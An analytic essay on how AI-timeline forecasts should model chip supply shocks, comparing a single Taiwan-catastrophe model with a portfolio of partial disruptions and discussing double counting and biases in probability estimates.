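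It fails if the two losses are always identical. With the power law above, if losses add up, two identical losses are about 1.4 times as likely as two independent ones to exceed a large threshold. Under the minimum rule, they are half as likely. A modeller can avoid the problem by treating a war as one shock with one severity instead of as several input losses that coincide.

A late tail can also come from an unusually large number of shocks. Robert and Segers, in *Tails of random sums of a heavy-tailed number of light-tailed terms*, study this problem for insurers, whose total claims depend on both the number of claims and the size of each.

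Suppose there is a 10% chance that the whole five-year period is very tense, and that each input then has a 60% chance of a shock every year. Otherwise each input's annual chance of a shock is 10%, so the average is still 15%. If the 1.8-month delays add up, the 95th percentile rises from 12.6 months to 27. Under the minimum rule it stays at 9 months, because each of the five years can add at most 1.8 months. Clustered small shocks therefore produce a very late tail only if their delays accumulate within a year, or if each shock lasts longer when it follows another.

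### From delays to arrival dates

How shocks change the arrival dates depends on the forecast without them. Suppose the milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years. The next table adds shocks at the same average rates as before, spread evenly through each year. A shock counts only if it happens before the milestone's original date, and the portfolio's delays add up.

| Percentile | Date without shocks | Delay with one catastrophe | Delay with the portfolio |
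|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 1 year | 0.2 months | 1.3 months |
| 50th | 5 years | 4.7 months | 6.7 months |
| 90th | 9 years | 10 months | 12 months |
| 95th | 9.5 years | 29 months | 13 months |

The catastrophe moves the forecast's median by almost five months even though the median delay is zero. It delays about 7% of the runs due in the first five years past the five-year mark, which was the old median, so it takes longer for half of all runs to arrive. The shift in years is roughly the share of all runs that move past the old median (3.5%) divided by the share that arrives per year around it with the catastrophe included (about 9%). The same catastrophe would move the median less in a forecast with most of its dates close to the median.

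The two models give similar results at the 90th percentile but clearly different ones at the 95th. How much they differ also depends on the deadline. The chance that the milestone takes more than ten years is 9% with the catastrophe and 10% with the portfolio. The chance that it takes more than twelve years is 5% with the catastrophe and less than 0.1% with the portfolio.

The catastrophe delays the 10th percentile by about six days, and the portfolio delays it by less than six weeks. Both figures are too high, because a fab shock takes about five months to affect the chips running in data centres. For a milestone due in a year, only shocks in the first seven months matter, which reduces the chance of a relevant catastrophe from 3% to 1.8%.

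Software progress has moved the early tail far more. In August 2026, the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model-based forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress at least 1.7-fold by November. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had reached that speedup, and their forecasts moved sharply earlier. Both supply models can only delay the milestone, so neither can move the forecasts earlier.

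Supply shocks also explain little of a late tail that is already very long. When Lifland published his December 2025 forecast, he used his judgement to raise the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. A 3% annual hazard rate gives an 83% chance of a catastrophe over the 59 years to 2085, but a single catastrophe would delay a date in the 2080s by only 48 months.

Most of the late tail comes from uncertainty about how hard the milestone is and how quickly the inputs will grow. The AI Futures Project says the tail is long partly because compute and the number of human researchers grow more slowly in later years of the projection. A permanent slowdown in chip growth could push milestones back much further than a fixed delay would. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, a lasting slowdown delays harder milestones longer, so a modeller who expects a war to slow growth permanently should simulate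 the slower growth directly.

### One year and fifteen years

The length of exposure changes the two models in different ways. The next table uses the same yearly risks as the five-year comparison.

| Exposure | Model | Chance of any delay | Mean delay | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | One catastrophe | 3% | 1.4 months | 0 | 0 |
| 1 year | Portfolio, delays added | 56% | 1.4 months | 1.8 | 3.6 |
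| 1 year | Portfolio, scarcest input only | 56% | 1.0 months | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 15 years | One catastrophe | 37% | 17.6 months | 0 | 48 |
| 15 years | Portfolio, delays added | Nearly 100% | 20.3 months | 19.8 | 30.6 |
| 15 years | Portfolio, scarcest input only | Nearly 100% | 15.0 months | 14.4 | 19.8 |

Over one year, the catastrophe is too unlikely to affect the 95th percentile of the delay, though it would affect the 99th. The median delay would become 48 months only after 23 years of exposure.

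The total delay from a portfolio of shocks becomes more predictable relative to its mean over longer periods, because good and bad years average out. If delays add up, the standard deviation of the total is 48% of the mean after five years and 27% after fifteen. For a distant milestone, the shocks act like a steady delay of about 1.35 months a year, which a simple timeline model could represent fairly well by slowing chip supply growth instead of simulating each shock.

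Delaying a milestone leaves time for more shocks, which delay it slightly further. Counting those extra shocks raises the average delay to a milestone due in fifteen years from about 20 months to 23.

The one-year rows apply to forecasts centred on 2027. Suppose a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Allowing for the five-month lag, the single catastrophe reduces that chance by less than one percentage point, and the portfolio delays the milestone by less than a month on average. For these forecasts, errors in estimating the pace of software progress matter far more than the choice of supply model.

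Many forecasters think there is a substantial chance of later dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a deliberate slowdown. He advises people to prepare for superintelligence in 2027 and to have a fallback if it takes longer. Supply risk matters mainly if it does take longer.

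Ord's *Broad timelines* reports that an older forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still. Suppose these four groups of runs have one, four, eight and twenty years of exposure. With a 3% hazard rate, the catastrophe comes before transformative AI in about 19% of all runs. The latest group makes up less than a quarter of all runs but almost 60% of those in which the catastrophe comes first.

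A model should therefore base each run's exposure on its arrival date. Using one average exposure for the whole forecast would overstate the risk for early dates and understate it for late ones.

### A model with both kinds of shock

Nothing forces a forecaster to choose between the two models. A combined simulation could work as follows:

1. Draw the milestone's date without supply shocks, using the existing timeline model.
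2. For each year before that date, draw whether the rare catastrophe happens. If it does, draw its severity.
3. In years without a catastrophe, draw the partial shocks and count the scarcest input.
4. Convert the lost chips into a delay, and carry any remaining shortage into later years.

The AI Futures Project already builds its forecasts in a similar way. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues described three ways to predict when AI will automate coding, based on how much AI speeds up programmers, on AI companies' revenue, and on the length of tasks AI can complete. Each forecaster weighted the methods, and the project combined the results into one distribution. To allow for unknown bottlenecks, Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also gave each simulated run a 25% chance of having to take at least six months to get from automated coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything.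 Modelers could add a chance of a supply shock to each run in the same way.

The following table combines the 3% catastrophe with the five partial risks over five years. Partial shocks stop counting once the catastrophe happens, because the missing Taiwanese output is then the tighter limit. One version fixes the catastrophe's delay at 48 months, and the other makes delays of 12, 48 and 84 months equally likely.

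| Total delay | Catastrophe always 48 months | Catastrophe 12, 48 or 84 months |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.4 months | 11.4 months |
| Median | 5.4 months | 5.4 months |
| 90th percentile | 48 months | 15.6 months |
| 95th percentile | 49.8 months | 53.4 months |
| 99th percentile | 53.4 months | 87.6 months |

The median comes from the partial shocks, and everything from the 90th percentile upwards comes from the catastrophe. Letting severity vary leaves the mean and median unchanged, but lowers the 90th percentile by almost three years and raises the 99th by almost three. If a forecaster publishes only one late percentile, readers can't tell which of the two sets of assumptions produced it.

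The combined model also shows which assumptions deserve the most work. Doubling the yearly risk to each input raises the median delay from 5.4 months to 7.2. Doubling the catastrophe's hazard rate leaves the median unchanged, and if its severity is fixed, the 95th percentile moves by less than two months. But it raises the chance of a delay longer than a year from 14% to 27%.

Forecasters could publish separate distributions for runs with and without the catastrophe, along with the probability of each. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* calls for forecasts of AI progress in the event of a war, and a combined model would produce them without extra simulation. With a fixed 48-month catastrophe, the average delay is 11.4 months across all runs, but 5 months in the 86% that avoid the catastrophe and 50 months in the other 14%.

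Some forecasters already make both kinds of adjustment by hand, although they don't cite chip shocks as the reason. In December 2025, Kokotajlo moved all his model's dates back by a year, which is roughly the effect of a portfolio of shocks. He then widened both ends of the distribution and kept a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050.

In August 2026, Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030, and he reduced it to 60% because the model seemed too confident. If the dates before 2030 were evenly spread, a 3% yearly risk of a 48-month delay would account for about 3.5 percentage points of that ten-point reduction.

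## Can the probabilities be estimated without bias or double counting?

Forecasters can avoid most double counting by defining events carefully and making a small correction to the compute trend. Biased judgement is harder to remove, and it affects both models. People who work from a short list of causes overlook those not listed, while people who estimate a long list item by item usually give probabilities whose total is too high. Forecasters can use experience to correct their estimates of small shocks within a few years, but it gives them very little evidence about the risk of losing Taiwan.

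### Shocks already in the trend

Many timeline models extend past growth in computing power into the future. That growth happened despite fires, earthquakes and strikes, so the fitted trend already includes their average effect. A forecaster who extends the trend and then subtracts the expected losses from these events counts those losses twice.

Suppose there was a 20% chance of losing 5% of AI chip output in each of the years used to fit the trend, an average loss of 1% a year. If the trend predicts 100 units for next year, output without a shock would be 100/0.99, or about 101. If the risk stays the same, a simulation should start from 101. Four-fifths of runs then give 101 and a fifth give 96, so the average matches the trend's 100.

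Now suppose companies have run down their stocks, and the chance of such a loss doubles to 40%. In general, if $\ell$ is the average share of output lost, the forecast should be

$$\text{trend}\times\frac{1-\ell_{\text{future}}}{1-\ell_{\text{past}}}.$$

In this example, the result is 100 × 0.98/0.99, or about 99. A forecaster who subtracted the full 2% from the trend would get 98, a reduction about twice as large as the true one.

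The mistake hardly matters for losses this small, since losing 1% of a year's output delays the stock of AI chips by only two or three days. After the correction, a portfolio model that simulates shocks at their past rate and severity changes how much output varies from year to year but leaves its average on the trend. The model adds to the average delay only if the forecaster assumes that future shocks will be more frequent or more damaging than those in the fitted years. That assumption is reasonable when inventories are low and fabs are full, but the forecaster has to argue for it separately.

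A short fitting period makes the correction less reliable. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.5-fold annual growth covers the years since 2024. A shock with a 10% annual chance has a 73% chance of not occurring in a three-year period. If it occurred once, its rate in the data would be more than three times its long-run rate. The past loss in the formula should therefore be what chipmakers actually lost in those years. There has been no known large loss of AI chips since 2024, so the past loss is probably close to zero.

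No year in the data used to fit the model includes the loss of Taiwan's fabs, so a forecaster should add that risk in full. Forecasts based on suppliers' plans should also include the full risk of smaller shocks, because suppliers normally assume that their plants will keep running when they plan packaging capacity.

Double counting can also make the spread of a forecast too wide. Forecasters who have widened their distributions by hand and later simulate supply shocks should remove any part of the widening that accounted for supply disruption.

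### Events that overlap

Double counting can also happen inside a portfolio. Suppose an expert puts the yearly chance of a serious packaging stoppage at 5%, of which 3 percentage points come from the risk of a war over Taiwan. If the model uses the full 5% and also includes the war as a separate event, packaging will stop in almost 8% of simulated years. The packaging risk entered separately should cover only other causes, at about 2%.

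The simplest remedy is to define events by their cause instead of by the input they disrupt. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Cause | Chance per year | Logic | Packaging | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War over Taiwan, or a blockade | 3% | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| Severe earthquake in Taiwan | 2% | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| Export ban on memory materials, without fighting | 5% | – | – | Hit |
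| Accident or strike at a memory maker | 4% | – | – | Hit |
| Accident or strike at a packaging plant | 3% | – | Hit | – |
| Approximate total for the input | | 5% | 8% | 14% |

If the causes are independent, the chance of at least one disruption in a year is about 16%. A modeller who used only the bottom row and drew each input separately would get about 24%, because the war and the earthquake would each be counted three times.

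The definitions need rules for borderline cases. A packaging plant that runs out of fuel during a blockade belongs in the first row, because the blockade is the cause. A trade dispute that leads to a blockade counts as a trade dispute until the blockade begins. The war row needs a threshold, such as stopping half of Taiwan's chip exports for a month, to exclude border clashes that leave the fabs running. Each event can belong to only one row, though two causes can occur in the same year.

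Experts need to know these rules before giving estimates. A question about packaging should include the condition "assuming no war over Taiwan and no blockade". Accident rates based on the record since 2019 don't need this adjustment, because that record contains no such war.

### What a short list leaves out

Even with clear definitions, someone has to estimate the probabilities. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice gaps in a list of causes. They used a fault tree, a branching diagram of the ways a system can fail, to show why a car might not start.

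*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which one group of students saw a tree of reasons a car might fail to start. It had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) plus "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six branches missing. All the students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. The researchers then repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average.

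People who noticed the gaps should have moved the missing branches' share to "all other problems". The last column shows what that share should have been, based on the answers of people who saw the full tree.

| Group | Named branches | People | Share given to "other" | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | All six | 93 | 7.8% | – |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
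| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | All six | 13 | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics | Battery, fuel, engine | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start at all.

A single-catastrophe model is like a tree with one named branch. A modeler may add an allowance for other supply disruptions, but these results suggest it will be too small. The groups with shortened trees gave "other" between 30% and 49% of the share it should have received. Those ratios come from a question about cars, so they aren't a sound basis for correcting estimates about chips.

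*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about a subject made smaller errors with shortened fault trees but still adjusted too little. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* traced the problem mainly to causes that don't come to mind, and partly to unclear categories. Unclear categories could easily affect chip estimates, since a fire at a substrate plant might count as a loss of packaging or of materials.

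Portfolio models can also miss causes of disruption, especially shared ones. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran close together. A portfolio therefore needs an entry for shared causes that nobody has identified, and the modeler will likely set its probability too low.

### What a long list adds

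Long lists tend to have the opposite problem, because people's estimates for the separate items add up to more than their estimate for the whole. In one experiment, people estimated that heart attacks cause 22% of American deaths, cancer 18% and other natural causes 33%, a total of 73%. Another group estimated all natural causes together at 58%.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can bring different evidence to mind. If $s(A)$ is the strength of the evidence that someone sees for $A$, and $s(B)$ the strength for the alternative, the judged probability of $A$ is

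$$\frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}.$$

Unpacking $A$, meaning breaking it into specific parts, usually brings more evidence to mind and raises its judged probability. Unpacking the alternative lowers the judged probability of $A$.

Doctors make the same mistake. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 doctors at Stanford. Half of them assigned probabilities to two diagnoses and "none of the above", which received 50% on average. The other half were given three more diagnoses, and those three plus "none of the above" received 69%, although they covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" did for the first group.

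In another test, 52 physicians in Tel Aviv each estimated the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a heart attack patient. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average probabilities added up to 164%.

The excess also appears when one person makes all the estimates. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (*The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, 1997) had 115 people estimate the chances that a student was taking each of four possible majors. All but seven gave totals above 100%. The totals were higher when the evidence suited all four majors, as a statistics course did, than when it suited none of them well. News of a general chip shortage might similarly raise a forecaster's estimates for every input at once.

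*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* gives a formula for how the excess grows with the length of the list. In a simple version of its model, a person bases each judgement on $N$ examples that come to mind and then moves it towards 50%:

$$\text{judged probability}=\frac{NP+\alpha}{N+2\alpha},$$

where $P$ is the true probability and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. On average, $M$ parts then add up to more than the whole by

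$$\frac{(M-1)\,\alpha}{N+2\alpha}.$$

With 18 examples and $\alpha=1$, values chosen only for illustration, the judged probabilities of five parts add up to 20 percentage points more than the judged probability of the whole. The formula also turns a true risk of 2% into a judged risk of 6.8%, so it could inflate the risk of a single catastrophe too, but a portfolio repeats the error for every input.

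The same effect could have inflated Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's derailment estimates. Their five separate risks imply a 62% chance that at least one derails AI progress by 2043. A single question about derailment in general might have produced a lower figure.

But unpacking doesn't always raise estimates. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, asked 162 students questions such as how likely an animal-loving girl was to hate some types of pets. The average answer was 56%, but it fell to 45% when the questions named an atypical example first, as in "horses or some other types of pets". Naming a typical example, such as tarantulas, made no clear difference. *A note on superadditive probability judgment* (Macchi, Osherson and Krantz) also reports conditions in which the parts add up to less than 100%. A questionnaire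 that opens with specific examples, such as strikes or trouble at quartz mines, could therefore make supply disruption as a whole seem less likely.

The choice of categories may also affect the estimates, because people who know little about a question may start by giving each category an equal share of the probability. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* repeated earlier experiments on this tendency and found it clearly in a question about the weather, less clearly in one about sport, and not at all in one about business. If chip forecasters have this tendency, splitting memory into DRAM and HBM could raise the estimated total risk for memory without any new evidence.

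### Reconciling the parts with the whole

When the probabilities of the parts add up to more than the probability of the whole, either estimate could be wrong. The short list of diagnoses may have led doctors to overlook appendicitis, and if so, the longer list helped. But in the heart attack test, all four groups gave probabilities above the frequencies in the medical literature.

Several supply shocks can happen in one year, so their probabilities, unlike those of competing diagnoses, can correctly add up to more than 100%. The figure to compare is therefore the chance of at least one shock.

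Suppose a forecaster gives each of five independent supply shocks a 15% chance of happening in a given year. Together, these estimates imply a 56% chance of at least one shock that year, but when asked directly, the forecaster puts that chance at 40%. The two estimates would agree if the forecaster either lowered each risk to 9.7% or raised the direct estimate to 56%. The forecaster should use the record of past shocks to decide between these corrections.

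Asking yes-or-no questions can reduce the gap. Redelmeier and colleagues asked half of 149 medical students for the heart attack patient's chance of surviving the hospital stay, and the other half for the chance of dying. The average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. Forecasters could therefore start with a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI chip output will fall at least 10% below plan next year, before they estimate individual causes.

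*Support Theory* found a smaller excess when people estimated frequencies, so it may also help to ask how many of 100 similar years would include a shock. Replacing numbers with words probably won't help. In *Medicine in words and numbers*, doctors' estimates for three sets of diagnoses added up to more than 100% on both verbal and numerical scales.

Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. A forecaster who divides memory shocks into strikes, fires and contamination should also divide a Taiwan conflict into, for example, a short blockade, a long blockade and an invasion.

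### Which estimates can experience correct?

Small disruptions happen often enough for forecasters to learn from their mistakes. Turtel and colleagues scored forecasts on 452 questions about supply shocks over just four months. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the shock happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

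Always predicting the historical rate of shocks scored 0.095, where lower is better. GPT-5, a general-purpose AI model from 2025, read recent news and scored 0.120. An open model that the researchers had trained on past disruptions scored 0.079. A forecaster without such training would therefore be wise to start from the historical rate and adjust it cautiously for the news.

The researchers left out data from before 2022 to avoid the extreme volatility of the COVID-19 pandemic. This makes sense for forecasting ordinary disruptions, but it removes evidence about the severe ones that matter most for the late tail of an AI timeline forecast.

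Forecasts of a war over Taiwan are much harder to test than forecasts of small shocks. If one forecaster puts the risk of war at 3% a year and another at 6%, ten years without a war would favour the first by only about 1.4 to 1. But if one forecaster expects a small shock every year and another expects one every two years, ten shocks in ten years would favour the first by about 7 to 1.

Heavy news coverage may make a war over Taiwan seem more likely than it is. Slovic and colleagues compared two newspapers' coverage of 41 causes of death with people's estimates of how many Americans die from each. After controlling for the true death rates, the estimates correlated at 0.89 and 0.85 with the number of deaths each newspaper reported. They caution that public opinion may also influence what newspapers cover.

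A record of past events can also lead forecasters to underestimate future losses. People who live on flood plains tend to treat recent floods as the worst they need to worry about. A chip forecaster could make the same mistake by treating the 2022 flash memory contamination, the largest loss since 2019, as the worst an accident can do.

Both models therefore need wide ranges for their inputs, probably wider than feels natural. When people give ranges that they believe have a 98% chance of containing the true value, between 20% and 50% of true values fall outside. In one test, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and none of the seven ranges did.

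### How much detail is worth having?

Correlations are the hardest part of a portfolio to estimate. If two inputs each have a 10% yearly risk of a shock, the chance of going eight years without both being hit in the same year is 92% if the shocks are independent and 65% if a common event causes half the risk. A record as short as the one since 2019 is barely enough to distinguish the two cases.

Guessed correlations can also contradict each other. If memory and packaging have a correlation of 0.9, and packaging and logic also have a correlation of 0.9, the correlation between memory and logic must be at least 0.62. A model with eight inputs would need 28 correlations, and a table of 28 guesses would look far more precise than the evidence behind it. Using a few named common causes avoids most of these guesses.

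A single-catastrophe model avoids these guesses, but it leaves out partial shocks and so assumes they will do no more damage in future than they did in the years used to estimate the trend.

A reasonable compromise is to combine the catastrophe with one yearly draw for all ordinary disruptions. The forecaster can estimate the size of that draw from the historical record, then adjust it for current stocks and spare capacity. This approach doesn't require correlations between inputs and is detailed enough to forecast the world's computing power, though some other decisions need more detail.

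| Decision | Suitable model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting a milestone expected in 2027 | The existing trend, with a stated supply risk | Few shocks could reach data centres in time |
| Forecasting dates into the 2030s | Catastrophe plus one draw for ordinary disruptions | The catastrophe drives the late tail, and smaller shocks move the median |
| Choosing how much HBM an AI company should stock | Portfolio | The answer depends on memory's own risks and slack |
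| Deciding whether to subsidise fabs outside Taiwan | Catastrophe with several severities | Most of the benefit comes if Taiwan's output stops |
| Deciding where to put new packaging plants | Portfolio with named common causes | A new site may add a risk of its own |

Anyone who publishes a portfolio of shocks should give the total risk as well as each separate risk. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* found that people judged an outcome less likely when they saw its probability as several numbers instead of one. People who mentioned the total when explaining their answers did not show this effect.
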